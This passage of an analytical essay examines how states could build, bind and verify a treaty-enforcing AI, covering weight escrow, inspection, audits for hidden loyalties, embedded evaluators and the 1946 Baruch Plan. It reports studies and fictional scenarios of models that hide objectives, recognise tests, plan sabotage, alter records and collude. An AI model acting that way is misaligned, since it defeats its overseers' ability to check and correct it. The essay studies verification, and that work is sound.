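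The project would place half its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and would give the leaders of all the founding countries kill switches. If the technology allows, it would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed.

With nine founders, two-thirds means six, so the United States would need five of its eight partners to change the specification or unlock the weights. If each partner independently had a 20% chance of agreeing to rig the machine, the chance of getting at least five would be about 1%. At 50% each, it would be 36%.

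Most of this protection comes from the condition that the founders agree, because the two-thirds vote requirement is a weak barrier. The United States and the other founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the vote requirement alone. MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out the founders' agreement, a gap that a negotiator for Canada ought to notice.

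The plan offers much less to countries outside the founding group. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, since he presumes the United States would not accept that. Countries outside the founding group would together have at most 33% of the votes, too few to block anything the founders agreed on. Countries that joined no project but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the AI, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would decide who is in good standing. MacAskill admits that so small a group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control.

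This arrangement would therefore protect the partners from A much better than B from the partnership. Five governments would probably not vote for a machine that favoured A over Canada, but they might well vote for one that favoured all nine over B, so their votes on that question would not be independent. C would not get a vote or a kill switch, or any shares, because it is not a country.

The timing should worry B too. MacAskill wants the treaty to be interim, to avoid fixing major decisions too early, with permanent terms agreed within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The partners' influence comes largely from threats they could make beforehand, such as withholding chip-making equipment. If the United States no longer needed that equipment when the permanent terms were negotiated, its position would be much stronger. Forethought describes *The International AGI Project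 Series* (2026) as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and does not currently plan to continue most of it.

### England after 1688

Economists have long used England as an example of how a ruler can gain from sharing power. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, argues the case. The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century forced people to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his bankers. Lenders knew that no court could make a king pay, so they lent little and charged high interest. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control over taxation and a say in spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will.

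Government debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on some loans in the early 1690s and 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that the Crown could borrow more because it could no longer easily break its promises to lenders. Many people who would suffer from a default, or their allies, sat in Parliament, and Parliament had removed two kings within fifty years. The judges and the Crown kept Parliament from behaving as the kings had.

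Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh disputed part of this in a 2006 article on British debt between 1690 and 1790. They found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain's debt per person stayed below Holland's until about 1780. Britain did borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well, but Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

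North and Weingast suggest that A could gain from binding itself, perhaps in trade, foreign investment or relief from the threat of war. But if outsiders need forty years of good behaviour before they believe in the new arrangement, most of that gain will come too late to influence A's current leaders. State B also has to decide once, whereas the lenders could lend a little, see whether the government repaid, and then lend more.

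Parliament's protection against the king also depended on its own strength. It could refuse him money and, as a last resort, raise an army. An enforcer that stopped all armies but A's would leave no one able to check A as Parliament could check the king.

### When the builder can take back the pledge

This problem affects every device that relies on a penalty. Let m be the penalty and x the chance that A, using its new power, can avoid it, for example by capturing the chips before the host destroys them. A would then expect to lose (1 − x)m by cheating, so the penalty deters A only if:

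(1 − x)m ≥ V_D

If A would gain 100 by defecting and has no chance of escaping the penalty, a penalty of 100 is enough. If A has an even chance of escaping, the penalty must be 200, and if the chance is 80%, it must be 500. As A's advantage grows, both its gain from defecting (V_D) and its chance of escape (x) rise, so the required penalty increases fastest when A is most tempted. A device that convinced B at signing could therefore be too weak to deter A five years later, even if nobody has tampered with it.

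Patell and Guest note that A would have to strike its victim and the escrow holder at the same time. Spreading the deposit among several hosts makes this harder, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might still be able to do it.

Arrangements that require regular permission are more reliable than those that require somebody to act. If the safeguard is a host country's power to destroy the chips, that country has to notice an attack and destroy them within minutes. Under MacAskill's scheme for the weights, A could not use the machine without the consent of five other governments, so they could block it by doing nothing. But the weights must be decrypted somewhere to run, and whoever controls that building might copy them. A could also threaten the governments.

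### The next machine

Even if A can't defeat a binding device, it may be able to replace the bound system with one that lacks the device. A binds one enforcer, one fleet of drones or one generation of chips while its engineers work on the next. The bound system may even help design its successor.

Patell and Guest suggest guaranteeing that each system will help to build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make an AI's behaviour last that reliably. If each replacement had a 98% chance of keeping the guarantee, the guarantee would have about a 67% chance of surviving twenty replacements. An enforcer meant to last for centuries would probably need many more than twenty.

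They also suggest, more speculatively, extending automatic degradation so that trying to build an unconstrained system would trigger the penalty. Somebody would have to detect the attempt, which runs into the earlier problem that 1,160 chips fit in a modest building.

If a guarantee really did pass from machine to machine, it would also stop engineers from correcting mistakes in an AI's goals. A builder could use the same technique to make a hidden loyalty permanent.

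## Checking that the machine is the one promised

A binding device protects state B only if state A has bound the right machine, so B needs to inspect the enforcer during specification time, while it can still refuse to sign.

### What inspectors could examine

A could open five things to B's inspectors.

| Inspectors examine | Belief it supports | How A could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | The rules are fair | Train the machine for something else |
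| Training records | The machine follows the written rules | Hand over edited records |
| Behaviour in tests | The machine follows the written rules | Train it to behave well in tests |
| Internal signals | The machine follows the written rules | Hide the loyalty where nobody can read it |
| Running copies | Nobody alters the machine later | Run another machine elsewhere |

Training records include the data A used and the scores it gave the machine's answers. If A rewarded rulings that favoured A, inspectors might find the examples. But A could show them the records of an honest training run and deploy a machine trained in a different one. B could ask A to repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run while inspectors watch, and compare the results with the records. That works only if the same calculation gives exactly the same result each time, which is hard to arrange when thousands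 of chips work together.

Testing behaviour is simpler. Inspectors can give the enforcer a border dispute, swap the names of A and B, and see whether the ruling changes. They can also look inside the machine as it works, using tools that translate some, but not all, of its internal signals into concepts a person would recognise.

Once inspectors are satisfied with a machine, they must check that it is the one in service. They can use an algorithm such as SHA-256 to compute a short fingerprint of its files, then compare it with the fingerprint of every running copy. Janet Egan, a technology and security researcher, says in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that American AI chips already have a secure component that can fingerprint the program the chip ran and sign the result. Engineers have only begun to work out how to use this for treaties.

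B could also pick past rulings at random and have the registered machine repeat them. If n random checks all match, B can be 95% sure that fewer than about 3 in n rulings came from some other machine. With 300 matching checks, that limit is about 1%. If A swapped machines only once in 10,000 rulings, B would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching a swap. Even then, B would know only that the registered machine made the rulings, and a registered machine that favours A would still pass every check.

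### Proving that something is absent

A can prove that the enforcer has an off switch by using it, but to prove that it has no hidden loyalty, A would have to show that it would rule fairly in every situation it might face. Inspectors could test it on 10,000 disputes and miss the one where it would favor A, perhaps a crisis in which A's army has already crossed the border.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's maker can plant some behaviours that no practical test will detect. Ordinary tests already struggle with cruder cases. In the experiment with narrowly loyal models mentioned earlier, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning occasionally exposed a model once the auditors knew whom it served, but that checking the training data worked better.

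The claim that A has no second system is hard to prove for a different reason. A signed record from a chip shows what that chip did, but it can't show that A has no other chips. Egan compares the task to accounting for nuclear material, and thinks the world probably already contains a lot of computing power that nobody tracks. Suppose A owns two million chips and B can account for 99.9% of them. The missing 2,000 are more than the 1,160 that were enough to break a training limit in the earlier example.

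Some negative claims can be checked because cheating leaves a trace. Tim Fist, who appears alongside Egan, points to the roughly 300 monitoring stations that listen for underground nuclear tests. A hidden cluster of 1,160 chips would be hard to spot from its power use, because it would draw only a megawatt or two, as plenty of factories do. The concentration of the chip industry helps B more. Fist says that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and TSMC makes about 90% of those, so B could try to count chips as they leave the factory. If A makes its own chips, B would need to have had inspectors in A's factories from the start.

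### What audits of current models have found

A 2025 Anthropic experiment resembles B's problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

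Human teams can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Success depended mainly on searching the training data and reading the model's internal signals.

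*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most had learned not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58% with the best extra tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the models did worse, but the investigator had no tool for searching the training data.

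These figures probably overstate the investigator's ability. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so a successful run might also contain nine wrong accusations, and State B would have no answer key to identify them. The success rate also depended heavily on how the model was trained. When the researchers taught the behaviour through example conversations and then penalised confessions, the average fell to 22%, and no tool improved much on plain chat. A builder who wanted to hide something would choose that kind of training, or one that made the behaviour even harder to detect.

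Auditors may have missed some behaviours because the models barely had them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. However, the screening compared them with Qwen3-14B, and AuditBench's main results come from a larger model, so weak behaviours may not explain much of the 22%.

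Suppose B sees a 30% chance of a hidden loyalty, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit that catches 58% of loyalties finds nothing, B's estimate falls to about 15%. If the audit catches only 22%, the estimate falls to 25%. The middle power described earlier, which could tolerate a 10% risk, would need an audit that caught 74%. The nuclear-armed rival, which could tolerate only 0.5%, would need one that caught almost 99%. Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to, because a loyalty that fools an auditor once will probably fool a similar auditor again.

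Auditors do much better when the machine isn't concealing its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The AI agent alone flagged only one saboteur. It had noticed incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged its scores over about 2,100 transcripts.

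### Machines that recognise a test

In one of those transcripts, an employee pressed the model to release another AI without permission. In its private reasoning, the model mentioned its goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was real or a test. It noted that if this was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, as a loyal model would have, so an inspector who saw only the reply would have judged it loyal.

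In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models spot tests by showing them transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well have closed the gap.

Testing for hidden loyalty is harder with an enforcer than with a chatbot. Inspectors can disguise a test of a chatbot as an ordinary conversation, but they can't convincingly pretend to have given a machine control over every army. A rigged enforcer could rule fairly through years of trials and start to favour its builder only when it could see that a rival's missiles no longer worked. Reading its reasoning might expose the plan, if the machine reasons in words and writes down what it actually relies on.

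A builder's own tests sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By early December, Zvi Mowshowitz was already describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. For B, the decision is mildly encouraging, because the company gave up a launch. But OpenAI itself disliked the fault. A builder that had deliberately planted a loyalty would have no reason to stop a release when its tests confirmed that the loyalty worked.

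### Outsiders inside the laboratories

B would rather have its own people in the building. The closest thing so far is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to admitting some in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Before that, outsiders had usually seen much less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI abilities, had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR did not attempt to judge the model's alignment. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

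Anthropic's new terms are considerably better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

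The results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So an embedded evaluator can publish a disagreement. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

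That reason is probably sincere, and it would apply even more strongly between states. Most of the facts that would convince B that A's training was honest would also help B build its own enforcer. An honest A would hide them to protect its lead, and a dishonest A would also want to hide its dishonesty, so secrecy doesn't help B tell the two apart. Thieves could also exploit inspectors' access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

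OpenAI has moved more slowly. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

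On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

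The companies also choose and sometimes pay their examiners. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

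B would want an examiner that A could not dismiss. One step toward this is for a single body to examine several rivals on the same terms, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Another is for rivals to examine each other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies ran their own tests on each other's models. They tested only public models, though, so neither company had to show its rival anything that customers couldn't already use.

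### Inspecting warheads without seeing them

Arms inspectors have long had to check objects whose design the owner would not reveal. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used an X-ray scanner at a Soviet missile factory. Fist explains that the scanner let them measure a missile's diameter, and so tell whether it was a banned type, without exposing the rest of the design.

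Warheads are harder to check because measuring their radiation can reveal their design, which is secret. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their answer was an "information barrier". A detector inside a sealed system would check whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium, and whether there was more than an agreed amount, and the system would show only a green or red light.

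The inspectors would have to trust the box that checks the warheads. If the owner built it, it might show green for a lump of lead, and if the inspectors built it, it might secretly record the warhead's design. The owner would also want to keep any device that had been near a warhead, so the inspectors couldn't take it home and open it up.

Engineers proposed getting round this with duplicates. The owner builds, say, ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and four others to take apart. Those four have never been near a warhead, so they hold no secrets. If the owner has rigged two of the ten, the inspectors have a two-in-three chance of finding a rigged box among the four. The owner has only an 11% chance that the inspectors measure with a rigged box and find nothing wrong with the four, and rigging more boxes or fewer doesn't improve those odds.

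By 2002 the three parties had finished most of the technical and legal groundwork, but the two governments had lost interest, and neither submitted any of its weapons material for inspection under the scheme.

B could check the enforcer's hardware by random sampling. A would supply spare chips, and B would choose some at random to take apart. Sampling doesn't work for the trained model, because every copy holds the same numbers. If one copy has a hidden loyalty, they all do, and B could take any of them apart without recognising the loyalty.

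A more expensive version might help. A could train ten enforcers separately, and B could choose one at random to put into service and examine the other nine as harshly as it liked. If A rigged only one, the rigged machine would have a 10% chance of being chosen. If A rigged all ten, B would have nine chances to find a hidden loyalty. Even an audit that caught only 22% of rigged machines would have about an 11% chance of missing all nine, if the misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because A would use its best method of concealment every time. A would also have to pay for ten training runs and show B nine sets of secrets.

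### Huawei's source code

Britain spent about a decade inspecting equipment for its telephone networks from Huawei, a Chinese company it did not fully trust. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, at its own expense, where security-cleared staff could examine its products and their source code, the instructions that programmers write. From 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw the centre.

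The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and it repeated this in 2019. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the Huawei software running in British networks had been built from the source code it had studied. Another was poor engineering. A single product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four versions.

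The officials said they did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. But an attacker could exploit accidental defects without planting any, and a planted one would look like the rest. Inspectors could face the same difficulty if A trained its enforcer carelessly, because they would find many odd rulings and couldn't tell which ones A had intended.

In July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to change suppliers and make its products still harder to assess. Britain could accept limited assurance because it could buy from someone else later. Checking the equipment was also easier than B's task would be, because experts can read source code line by line.

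### Using AI to check AI

Inspecting an enforcer may involve more material than people could read, so B would probably use AI inspectors. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said that AI could be more transparent than people, so that its users could verify to one another that it works in a particular way. With A's permission, B could run a copy of A's enforcer through a million disputes and watch its internal signals each time, which it could not do with a human diplomat.

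Shulman also sees that if you asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommended a rule that suited OpenAI, you would have reason to doubt the advice. People would need ways to test claims that an AI adviser is honest. One of his examples, in which sceptical American conservatives hear the case for vaccines from a chatbot built by conservatives, suggests a partial remedy. Doubters could ask an AI made by their own side. By the same logic, B should give more weight to a clean report from its own AI than to one from A's.

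B's AI might not be good enough, though. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which the American government orders two rival companies' AIs to examine each other. One of them, Agent-4, is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the other correctly becomes confident of this. But Agent-4, which is cleverer, has already altered its own records and points out everything suspicious about its accuser, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. In China, officials ask their own AI to interpret the published results, but it is secretly Agent-4's ally and steers them towards doubting the verdict.

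In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), the United States and China stop their arms race by agreeing to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, that will enforce the treaty. Both countries make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and engineers from each country monitor the other's work. But the two AIs that design Consensus-1 also advise the people overseeing it. They build it to serve their own goals, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

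This story shows a gap in the inspections described so far, though fiction proves nothing about what will happen. Each government checked that the machine did not favour the other, and it didn't. But they missed the rigging because neither had an adviser independent of the machine's designers.

B could reduce this risk by having separate teams build several inspectors, preferably from different data, and by testing each one on models with planted loyalties, as in the auditing games. An inspector that repeatedly missed loyalties that simpler tools had found would be either incompetent or compromised, and B should drop it. However, a compromised inspector that recognised the trial could still pass it and then lie about the real enforcer.

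C, which has no AI of its own, might reasonably be reassured if inspectors from both A and B approved the enforcer, since rival states seldom gain from the same lie. In the scenario *AI 2027*, however, the rival states' AIs do gain from the same lie.

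## Who gives up power first

Inspectors can't examine an enforcer until it exists, but state A, which is building it, may want state B to stop work on its own AI long before then. A has a fair argument, because it would need years to build the machine, test it and open it to foreigners. If B built a rival in that time, there would be two enforcers and nothing to keep the peace between them.

But B's project is also its best alternative to accepting. If B is the nuclear-armed rival described earlier, and closing the project cuts the value of refusing from 5 to −40, A could offer an enforcer ten times as likely to be rigged and B would still be better off accepting it. B therefore wants to see the finished enforcer before it gives anything up.

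On the day before A switches the enforcer on, A has a machine that no rival can match, and its own army is not yet subject to that machine. To keep its promise, A must give up this advantage just when it is most valuable. B can foresee this and does not want to have disarmed by then. The order problem is that each side wants the other to give up power first, because whoever goes second can still change its mind.

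### An enforcer for the atomic bomb

The closest precedent dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed an international authority to control them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plans behind this offer. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, suggested that countries first share basic science and then admit inspectors, with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses last. A State Department version the next month allowed the stages to overlap.

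In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that would work in stages, each meant to build confidence for the next. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, the Soviets accepted the stages mainly in return for tying the commission closely to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

To prepare the American position, a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, whose members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The board thought inspection alone would fail, since a country needs much the same mines and plants for atomic power as for bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. If a country then started a dangerous plant of its own, that would be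 a clear sign to everyone that it was seeking bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme broke down.

The board's first draft said almost nothing about the order of steps beyond starting with a survey of raw materials. Acheson's committee insisted on more detail. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb at once would leave the Soviets stronger. The board feared that a timetable would write distrust of other countries into the plan and give it a "made-in-America" stamp, but it added a chapter on the transition.

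Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but would not affect how well the finished system worked. They left most of the order to negotiation. They assured American readers, however, that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so that the United States would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway. A Soviet reader had good reason to find this alarming. Acheson added in his covering letter that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs on any particular date.

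### Bombs last or bombs first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American offer. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto. He wanted punishment to be swift because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to make a bomb within twelve months. The United States would not stop making bombs, dispose of those it had or hand over its know-how until the system of control was working.

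Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, with free access for its staff | All countries ban atomic bombs and destroy their stocks within three months |
| Later steps | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Countries agree on a system of control |
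| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws, while the Security Council keeps its veto |

Only the United States had bombs, so Gromyko's first step would have disarmed it while other countries gave up nothing. Wu notes that the Soviets themselves recognised that nobody could guarantee a second agreement, on control, would follow the first. In a press report, *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past), Gromyko defended his proposal by arguing that only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace, and that no inspection could. Truman, unwilling to rely on cooperation, wrote to Baruch that July that Americans should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that nobody else could arm against them.

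Baruch's order had the opposite fault. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The plan asked them to reveal both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could withdraw with almost no loss. The Soviets could not have taken back what they had revealed, and the inspectors' maps of their plants would also have shown American bombers where to strike.

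When the Soviets asked for a date on which the United States would give up its bombs, the Americans answered that they would do so at the stage that showed the world the safeguards were adequate. The commission would judge when each stage was complete, and most of its members were friendly to the United States. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation expected any control body to be American in practice.

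Baruch spent much of the negotiation fighting over the veto. Critics such as Acheson and Wallace thought this was beside the point, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to threaten war whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. That criticism would not apply to an AI enforcer, which could punish a state without other states having to fight, so a veto over its punishments would be a real power, much like an override key.

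On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that Gromyko had switched to English to repeat his objection to losing the veto. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviets could block it. The Council failed to agree and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, and the talks continued until November 1949.

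Neither country stopped work in the meantime. The American stock of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. Some Americans wanted to use the lead while it lasted. A military analyst, George Eliot, proposed in a 1949 book that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

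### Could another order have worked?

Wallace's complaint suggests a bargain that nobody fully tried. The United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began, and dismantled some of them each time the Authority took over another Soviet plant. Each side would have given something up at every stage. The State Department's overlapping stages would have allowed this, and the Acheson board had expressly left the order open. Wu also faults the American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and neglecting what the Soviets needed.

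Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any order of steps would have succeeded. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, believed he could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up making his own bomb. The introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, says that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Smith (1946), then the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and told Washington that inspection was the basic issue.

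Later events give Smith some support. In January 1952, according to an American document in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD, the Soviets proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. This removed the dispute over which should come first, at least on paper, but the Soviets still refused to let the control body interfere in a country's domestic affairs, and the two sides reached no agreement. This is an imperfect test, because by then both countries had bombs and relations were much worse.

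I find the second reading more convincing, though it puts too much of the blame on Stalin. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them bargaining power and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Truman would not disarm until he was sure of the Soviets, and Stalin would not allow the inspections that might have reassured him. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had been very different, such as if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the two countries had been equally armed and could have made matching concessions. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

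The order of steps in Baruch's plan may not have caused its failure, but it would have worried even a leader far more trusting than Stalin. The plan would also have required the Soviets to stop when their prospects were improving every month. Bush and a colleague had told the American government in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviets caught up about four years after the first American test. State B would be in a similar position if it thought its own enforcer was three years from completion, and State A would have to offer it a great deal to stop.

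AI may make the bargain even harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, so a latecomer can more or less catch up. They see no such plateau for AI. If there is none, B would lose more by stopping and A would lose more by sharing.

### Many small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way around the order problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may find that the other then refuses to pay. If they take turns giving a thousand dollars at a time, neither risks more than a thousand, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Each payment depends on the one before, whereas Gorbachev made his cuts without asking for anything in return.

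Suppose A and B divide their bargain into ten steps. At each step, B closes some of its laboratories and A puts some of its weapons under joint control. Each completed step is worth 3 points to each side. At any step, either side can cheat by taking the other's concession and giving nothing, which is worth 10 points to the cheater but ends the exchange.

| Step | Value of finishing honestly from here | Value of cheating now |
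|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 |

From step eight, when only three steps remain, each side gains more by cheating than by staying honest. Both sides can work this out in advance, so at step seven neither expects the other to go on. Each can then gain at most 3 by being honest at step seven, but 10 by cheating, so both would cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to step six and each step before it, so neither side takes even the first step.

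Few governments would follow this reasoning all the way back to step one, but B's would ask what would keep A honest at the end. A must have something valuable that would last beyond the tenth step and that it would lose by cheating. An honest side gains 3 at the tenth step, so whatever follows must be worth at least 7. At the δ of 0.9 used earlier, trade worth only 0.8 a year from next year onwards would be enough.

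Alternatively, the two sides could avoid having a last step. If each completed step leads to another with probability p, honesty is worth 3/(1 − p) on average, which is at least 10 when p is 70% or more. Schelling similarly thought rivals hoping for a grand settlement might do well to keep some minor disputes open, so that they always had something left to negotiate.

Smaller steps also help if they reduce the gain from cheating. With a hundred steps, each worth 0.3 to complete and 1 to cheat on, the trade that follows would need to be worth only 0.7 to deter cheating.

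### Switching an enforcer on in stages

One way for A and B to divide the enforcer's powers is to begin with a trial in which the machine hears disputes and publishes rulings but has no force to carry them out. A could gain very little by cheating at this stage, so B would learn little about A's intentions or the machine's loyalty. The trial would be better at finding honest mistakes. C, for example, could see what the machine counts as coercion before it had the power to enforce that definition.

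A and B could also hand over one rule at a time, starting with those that any outside observer can check. This brings back the problem of 1946 on a smaller scale. If the enforcer dealt with troops first and computer intrusions later, B would be disarmed before A. They would have to pair the rules so that both gave up about the same amount of power at each step. Tanks are easy to count, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is not, and that countries are likely to disagree about how much it adds to their power. B could withdraw its tanks from the border without knowing what A had given up in exchange.

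A partial mandate would limit where the enforcer acts or how much force it has. It might police a single border for ten years, or have only a hundred interceptors. B would lose a strip of land but keep its army if the enforcer turned out to favour A.

If the outsiders voted every five years on whether to renew the enforcer's powers, those powers would depend on its past conduct, and there would be no known last step. If A expected fair behaviour to win each vote at least 70% of the time, the gain of 10 in the example would not be worth the risk. Unlike an expiry date, a vote would also let the outsiders add powers, and including C among the voters would give it a say that it has in no other scheme. All of this depends on the enforcer standing down when it loses a vote.

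### The step that cannot be small

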